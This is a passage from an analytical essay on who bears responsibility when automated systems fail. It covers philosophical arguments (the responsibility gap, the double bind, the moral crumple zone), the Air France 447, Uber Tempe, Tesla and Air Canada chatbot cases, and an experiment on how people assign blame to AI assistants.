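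Woods contrasted this with referring a patient to a human specialist. People generally hand over authority and responsibility together, so the specialist takes charge of the problem instead of only advising the person in charge. A machine cannot take on that responsibility, but the company that sells it could. If a company supplied diagnoses and took responsibility for the wrong ones, a doctor could refer a scan to it much as to a specialist.

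Calling the machine a tool instead of an agent would not free its user from the double bind. Woods reports that researchers had already observed the bind with decision aids that did not use AI, and in automated plants whose designers had not thought through the operator's new job as a supervisor.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The double bind concerns people who are responsible but have too little authority. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

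He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle well because the operating manual specifies how the machine will behave, and so transfers control from manufacturer to operator. If a house burns down because its owner used a candle normally but carelessly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

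Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground it can cross. It stores a picture of each stretch of terrain with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle then drives into a hole. The operator did not order the move. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and had no faults, and that the vehicle acted on experience it acquired after landing. According to Matthias, neither had enough control over the decision to be held responsible for it. He calls the growing class of such cases the responsibility gap.

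Some of these machines have to make mistakes to improve. A lift system that learns by trial and error might learn to send idle lifts to the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, then have to unlearn this when the conference ends. In Matthias's example, such a system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

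Adding a human supervisor often does not close the gap. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check every result, there would be no need for the program. In other cases, the machine has better information than its supervisor or acts too quickly for the supervisor to keep up. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible for the same reason.

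The argument's weak point is that people can foresee a type of failure without being able to predict when it will happen. Suppose tests show that the lift system leaves somebody waiting for half an hour once in every 100,000 trips. In a building with 5,000 trips a day, that will happen about 18 times a year. The manufacturer cannot know which passengers will be affected but can know roughly how many, and could add a rule that any call older than five minutes takes priority. The manufacturer has full control over the decision to leave out that rule.

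Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not rule out errors. That is true, but people are often responsible for taking a known risk. Nyholm gives the example of somebody who chooses to use equipment they know is dangerous, which runs on a randomising algorithm. They cannot predict what it will do, yet they are responsible for the harm. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

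The remaining gap is smaller than the one Matthias describes. It consists of types of failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even with careful testing. Matthias points out that society already compensates victims when nobody is to blame, by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance.

Sometimes someone is to blame, but others cannot work out who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to ascribe as a system becomes more complex. If forty engineers at three companies contributed to a lift, it may take months to discover which of them removed the five-minute rule. Better records would help with this, but only if such a person exists.

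Neither problem comes from the word "agent". Matthias says his argument does not depend on whether the machine is really intelligent, because the gap concerns the human side of the relationship.

### Collaboration under human leadership

Nyholm disagrees with this objection. He thinks that treating a machine as a collaborator directs attention to the people it works for, and that worries about a responsibility gap are most plausible when people imagine the machine acting alone.

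Nyholm distinguishes a child who decides to play with her toys from one who rakes leaves because a parent asked her to. The parent may be watching in both cases, but only the raking is a collaboration, since the child is serving the parent's goal. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Automated cars likewise serve goals that people set. Passengers choose the destination, while designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and obeying traffic rules. Nyholm concludes that one or more of these people must be responsible for what the car does, but that it is difficult to determine which.

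He suggests asking who is supervising the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and professional roles matter too. The table applies three of these questions to the air traffic control programs.

| Question | SAINTEX under automatic allocation | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | The controller | The controllers |
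| Who decides whether it acts? | A program, by rules that the designers wrote | The controllers, by delegating |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The designers' | The controllers' for strategy, the designers' for safety margins |

For STAR, most of the answers to Nyholm's questions point to the controllers. For SAINTEX, they point to different parties, although the controllers in the experiment regarded themselves as legally responsible for any error. Nyholm does not claim that his questions settle such cases, and they do not settle who should answer for SAINTEX, but they do show that the designers are among those who may be responsible.

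The comparison with the bank robbery is less helpful for accidents, because the adult intended the robbery, whereas nobody intends an automated car to hit a cyclist. A closer comparison is a child who breaks a window while raking leaves, where the parent's responsibility depends on whether they could have prevented it. Nyholm's idea of supervision is also very broad, since it includes commanders who would stop using a military robot if it performed badly and engineers who would update its software. This kind of supervision can prevent later accidents, but it does not give anyone control over an accident as it happens.

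According to Cañas, collaborators share responsibility when they supervise each other, and each one's share depends on how well they can do so. Research on attention can therefore help set the limits of a person's responsibility. He cites an experiment by Mishler and Chen on two kinds of alarm in an automated car. One signalled drivers to take over. With the other, the car stayed in control and drivers had to judge whether it was correcting the problem properly. Drivers responded faster and more accurately when they took over. On Cañas's principle, a manufacturer that chooses the second arrangement should hold its drivers less responsible, because it has made them worse supervisors.

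Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost all control of a machine and could neither stop nor update it. He argues that such cases need a separate analysis and should not determine how people assign responsibility for machines they can control.

### A share for the machine

Strasser also compares machines to children but reaches a different conclusion. In her view, adults bear more responsibility than children partly because they are better at foreseeing the consequences of an action and intervening in time. An automated system may be better than its user at both.

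In Strasser's example, a driving instructor sitting beside a learner bears more responsibility because she can handle dangerous situations that the learner cannot. If an assistance system with the same abilities replaced her, it should, by the same reasoning, bear more responsibility than the learner. But existing social rules treat every machine as a tool, so under them only people can be responsible. Strasser thinks society should reconsider those rules for some machines, so that person and machine share responsibility.

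Her proposal covers only cases in which both the person and the machine can intervene. She excludes machines under a person's complete control, machines that nobody can influence once they have started, and programs that only give advice. She also assumes, without trying to prove it, that some machines have a minimal form of moral agency.

The abilities she compares show how much control each party had, but control alone does not make a party answerable. A guard dog hears an intruder long before its owner does, but is no more answerable as a result. Suppose a court decided that the assistance system was 60% responsible for €10,000 of damage. If the manufacturer paid the €6,000, the court would in effect have held the manufacturer responsible. If nobody paid it, the victim would bear that loss. The original objection does apply here, because this proposal would assign responsibility to something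 that cannot bear it.

Strasser raises much the same difficulty herself. Machines cannot suffer from punishment, so it is unclear what would follow from holding one responsible. As a temporary solution, she suggests liability insurance for the machine, which would at least pay for the damage. She is right that a learner who had no time to react deserves less blame, but a court can reduce the learner's blame without shifting it to the car.

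### Authority without responsibility

If machines cannot bear responsibility, a cautious designer might decide never to give them the final say. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that people would sometimes die as a result. Toshiyuki Inagaki was an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan had devised the ten levels of automation with Verplank.

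They consider a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The car's computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes. To prevent an accident by either method, it has to recognise the danger and notice that the driver is not braking. A warning works only if the driver also responds to it. If these events are independent, then

- P(a warning prevents the accident) = P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds)
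- P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices the driver is not braking)

With invented probabilities of 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents about 66% of these accidents (the product of all three) and automatic braking prevents about 94% (the product of the first two). Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because its formula leaves out the third probability, which is at most 1.

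False alarms complicate the comparison. Inagaki and Sheridan note that unnecessary braking is more serious than an unnecessary warning, since another car may run into the back. Suppose one in 10,000 situations is dangerous with an inattentive driver, the others are safe, and the computer mistakes one safe situation in 1,000 for a dangerous one. Automatic braking would then prevent 0.28 more accidents per 10,000 situations than warnings would, but it would also brake unnecessarily about ten times. If the accidents are equally serious, automatic braking is better only if fewer than about 3% of those unnecessary stops cause one. Inagaki and Sheridan's case for machine authority therefore depends on how rarely the machine is wrong.

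Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. The computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel or briefly ignore the driver's steering. They call stiffening the wheel soft protection, because the driver can overcome it by pushing harder, and they call ignoring the steering hard protection. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

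The choice also affects who should answer for a mistake. Suppose the computer wrongly ignores a driver's attempt to swerve around a fallen branch. The driver had no authority at that moment, so by the reasoning behind the double bind, the driver should not answer for hitting the branch. The manufacturer decided that the computer would prevail and should answer for that decision. With soft protection, the driver keeps some authority and perhaps some responsibility, although not much if there was only half a second to notice the stiff wheel and turn it anyway.

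Inagaki and Sheridan similarly think it may be unwise to blame a driver who had almost no time to act merely because the rules gave the driver full authority. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances", which no driver can always manage.

If machines sometimes need authority, the people who gave it to them have to be responsible for how the machines use it. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes rules that Miller and others drew up, under which the people who design, develop and deploy a computing artefact share responsibility for it. Under these rules, they act responsibly only if they consider the wider system of people and technology in which the artefact will operate.

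### Who answers for a joint system?

Treating a human and machine as a joint cognitive system avoids the objection to calling the machine an agent, but it raises a similar one. If the two act as a single unit, it is unclear who is responsible for what the unit does, because a joint system can no more be punished than an autopilot can. Defining the system more broadly to include managers, manufacturers and regulators divides responsibility among so many contributors that none of them seems to bear much of it.

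Hollnagel's view of error appears to make this worse. Bade quotes a 1983 paper in which Hollnagel denied that "human error" refers to something observable, as "decision making" does. Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, advised avoiding the term and studying how human performance varies and how people keep it under control. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, describes a newer view in ergonomics that error is an effect of deeper trouble in a system, not its cause. Dekker also calls error a judgement that people make in hindsight. A critic could reply that if there are no errors, nobody has anything to answer for.

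Cañas describes a car that hits a pedestrian because its driver misinterpreted what the automatic system was doing. Considered separately, neither driver nor system did anything morally wrong, so he places the responsibility with the bad design of their interaction. But an inquiry that stopped at the design would have moved responsibility to something that cannot bear it, which is what critics say happens when people call machines agents.

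One can build a better reply from Hollnagel's and Woods's ideas by separating explaining an accident from deciding who is accountable for it. Explaining it means showing how it happened and what would make another less likely. Deciding who is accountable means working out who had a duty to prevent it, and whether that person had the knowledge and authority to do so. Hollnagel's objection to "human error" applies to explanations, in which the phrase often just labels what somebody did before things went wrong. Somebody may still have failed in a duty. Duties and broken promises are no more observable, in the way Hollnagel wanted, than human error is, yet people can judge whether somebody broke a promise.

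Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.0 because the decimal point is hard to see on the display. The ward is one nurse short, so nobody makes the usual second check. Four nurses have reported the same slip in the past year, and the manager who received the reports did nothing. An inquiry that concluded "human error" would stop at the nurse. A joint analysis would cover the display, the staffing and the four reports, and would lead to the manager, who had the authority to replace the pumps, and to the manufacturer, which could have tested the display on tired people. In this case, studying the whole system identifies more people who should answer for the overdose, and what specifically each should answer for.

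However, the analysis does not determine what each person's duties were. It can show that the manager's inaction contributed, but not that dealing with the reports was the manager's job. The choice of system boundary can also protect people from blame. If the hospital's managers define the system as the nurse and the pump, their own staffing decisions become part of the environment, which the analysis takes as given.

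Explanation and accountability are also hard to keep apart in practice, and Woods acknowledges a conflict in the title of *Conflicts between Learning and Accountability in Patient Safety* (2005). Nurses who expect punishment may stop reporting slips, so the hospital learns less. Some American state courts protect information that hospitals gather when investigating their own medical errors. This encourages honest reports, but an injured patient may need that information to find out who failed.

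In Woods's double bind, a doctor may follow a bad recommendation because the hospital punishes mistaken overrides more severely than mistaken acceptance. The way the hospital assigns blame is then one of the causes of the accident, so analysts of joint systems have to study who answers for what, even if they don't intend to blame anyone. A hospital can settle some of these responsibilities before an accident, for example by naming the person who must act on reports about the pumps and giving that person the money to replace them.

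## Who is blamed: accidents, court cases and experiments

Few companies settle in advance who will be responsible for an automated machine, so police, journalists and juries usually have to decide after something has gone wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a mistake in which the blame goes to whoever was closest to the machine. If the objection to calling machines agents is right, people should instead tend to blame the machine, and those who built and ran it should escape blame.

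### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator bears the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control over what it did, and the technology keeps its reputation.

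One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves, in a mode where the computers no longer prevented a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the two junior pilots pulled it up.

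The design of the aircraft then made recovery harder. The stall alarm sounded at first, but when the angle reached 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and the alarm stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the alarm restarted. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a while one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

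French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN reported only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish attributes this partly to aviation rules. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. They do not cover failures in the interaction between pilot and computer, such as an alarm that sounds when the pilot does the right thing. When such a failure leads to an accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

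The phrase "limited control" does not fully fit this case. The pilots had full authority once the autopilot disconnected, and Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. They did not understand what was happening, partly through their own fault and partly because of the design and careers spent mostly monitoring automatic systems. The press put nearly all of the blame on people who were only partly responsible. Elish also picked her cases and headlines without measuring how typical they were, so her article shows that moral crumple zones occur but not how often.

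Elish gives a counterexample herself. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, caused six known accidents in which patients received massive overdoses. A 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed one fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake". The victims' lawsuits were against the manufacturer, although people who worry about agent language would expect such a headline to protect it. Elish thinks it helped that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already located the fault.

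Describing machines as agents may even have made things worse for pilots. When Airbus introduced the A320, an earlier computer-controlled aircraft, a newspaper quoted an expert who said the plane would be "smart enough" to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Readers who believed this would probably have blamed the pilot for a later crash.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and the automated system and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

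| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, whom it went on to classify variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and a driver watching the road would have had Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent but did not brake |
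| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not represent a pedestrian who intended to cross the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company's operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

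Uber had also designed the system to wait for one second before any emergency braking, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the system could not prevent a crash after that second, it would not brake hard to make the crash less severe. Its braking limit was 0.71 g, which slows a car by about 16 miles an hour every second. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed by assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood and Arizona's inadequate oversight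 of the testing.

Uber's conduct was worse than that summary suggests. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its camera recordings would have shown operators looking away from the road, but Uber rarely checked them.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law forbids using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and later charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

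Neither the investigators nor the prosecutors assigned any of the blame to the machine. The investigators did describe it as if it were an agent, writing that it "detected" an emergency and "perceived" Herzberg as a new object, but this did not distract them from Uber's role. They had to establish what the system had registered, and when, before they could ask why Uber had designed it to ignore her earlier positions and to delay braking. There is no sign that agent language affected the prosecution either.

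Elish wrote about the crash before the criminal case was over, and the outcome partly fits her account. Vasquez, the person closest to the machine, was the only one prosecuted, although Uber had given her a monitoring task that people are known to do badly. But she could have braked at any time and chose to watch a show, whereas the Air France pilots were trying to save their aircraft. The stronger complaint is that nobody was prosecuted for removing the second operator or switching off the Volvo's automatic braking. An operator's obvious wrongdoing makes it easier to overlook decisions that several people made in an office months earlier.

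### Carmakers and their customers

Nyholm describes two crashes of automated cars in 2016 after which the companies took very different positions on who was responsible. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, the company wrote, "We clearly bear some responsibility". When a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the Tesla, the company said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Tesla also promised to improve its sensors, which implied that the sensors had helped to cause the crash.

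The difference seems to come from whether there was a customer to hold responsible, rather than from how the companies thought about their machines. Google was testing its own car, so there was no such customer. Tesla had sold its car with a system it told customers to supervise, and it relied on that instruction to deny responsibility.

A jury rejected this kind of defence in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a man driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The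 company said it would appeal.

The driver's and Tesla's percentages add up to 100, so Autopilot got no share. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to expect too much of Autopilot, and its name is an obvious example. If the jurors accepted this, agent language that presented the car as able to drive itself led them to hold Tesla more responsible, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. However, we can't tell the jurors' reasons from the percentages.

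Verdicts like this cannot show whether jurors are tempted to blame a machine, because a court divides fault only among people and organisations. A juror who thinks the car deserves 20% of the blame cannot assign it that share. Court cases therefore provide limited evidence about the confusion that critics fear, though the same rule also limits the harm that confusion can do in court.

### Air Canada's chatbot

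Of these cases, a dispute over two airline tickets comes closest to a company blaming its machine. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week of buying the first, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

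The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two addition errors. The fares, charges and taxes he lists give an overpayment of $670.88.

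Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". The "separate legal entity" wording is his interpretation, and Air Canada never explained its reasoning, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears of a company trying to pass responsibility to a machine.

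Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada anyway. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, such as a travel agent who sells an airline's tickets. A business is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers while doing their job. Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot's advice whether the chatbot was its agent in this sense or only software.

Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He assigned no share of the responsibility to the chatbot, and the result would probably have been the same if an employee had given the advice.

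This is a small precedent at most. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no information about the kind of chatbot it used and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. It did not claim that the mistake was unforeseeable, so Rivers did not have to consider anything like Matthias's responsibility gap. That claim would have been hard to make, because a company can ask its chatbot about each of its fare policies and compare the answers with the rules.

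### A tool that people hold responsible

Courts do not let people blame a machine, so experiments are a better way to find out whether people want to. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) recruited participants online, who each read one short story. In it, a driver reaches a junction in bad visibility while a car with priority approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that can give warnings, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was on in some versions and off in others, and the crash either happened or was avoided.

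The analysis covered 746 people. They rated how strongly they agreed that the driver was responsible, and that the assistant was, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). In a follow-up, another 194 people read crash stories in which the warning device did not use AI. The table shows the average rating with the device on minus the average rating with it off.

| | Driver's responsibility | Device's responsibility |
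|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |
| Device without AI, crash | 17 points lower | 14 points lower |

Participants strongly agreed that the AI assistant was a tool, yet they held it more responsible when it was on, which they did not do with the ordinary device. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a human-sounding voice doesn't seem to be the reason. This counts against the proposal to prevent confusion by calling machines tools, because these people already thought of the assistant as one. Labels may matter less than people expect. Nass's 1996 experiment also suggested this, since calling a computer a teammate had no significant effect.

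The result for crashes is weaker than the phrase "shared responsibility" implies. When the assistant was off, its average rating after a crash was 143 points below the driver's. The driver's rating cannot have been above 100, so the assistant's was at most −43. Adding the 47 points brings it to at most about 4, close to the middle of the scale. On average, participants did not clearly agree that the assistant was responsible for the crash. They only rejected the idea less firmly, and they still rated the driver 68 points higher.

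They were much readier to give the assistant credit. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant's rating was 86 points higher than when the crash happened, and about equal to the driver's. Bahrami suggests in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* that people relax their standards when nobody has been hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame one. Longin and colleagues also mention research on human advisers, whom people likewise hold more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. The result resembles the pattern in aviation, where people praised the automation and blamed the pilots.

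The reduction in the driver's responsibility matters more for the objection, because it could excuse a careless driver. It may seem surprising, since a driver with a working warning system has more information and less excuse. AI may not be the cause, however. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary device and 28 with the AI assistant, and the margins of error overlap. Longin and colleagues' main statistical model found no significant effect for the ordinary device, but the difference between the two studies is too small to show that AI reduces the driver's responsibility more than other devices do. The follow-up also included no stories in which the driver avoided the crash, so it cannot show whether people would give an ordinary device as much credit as the AI.

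The study does not test the word "agent" either. The stories called the AI an "assistant", and Longin and colleagues accept that this description may have influenced the judgments, though they doubt it. All the participants judged a written story about a device that gives simple warnings. Deroy expects people to see human qualities more easily in systems that offer richer interaction, such as ChatGPT, so people might assign more responsibility to a chatbot that discussed the route with the driver.

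The ratings covered only the driver and the assistant. A participant who thought the manufacturer had built a poor warning system could express this only by giving the assistant a higher rating. Some of the 47 points may therefore be blame for the company, just as someone who says "the computer made a mistake" may be complaining about whoever programmed it. To find out whether people who blame an AI excuse its maker, researchers would need to ask participants about the maker as well, and describe the same device to some as an agent and to others as a tool.
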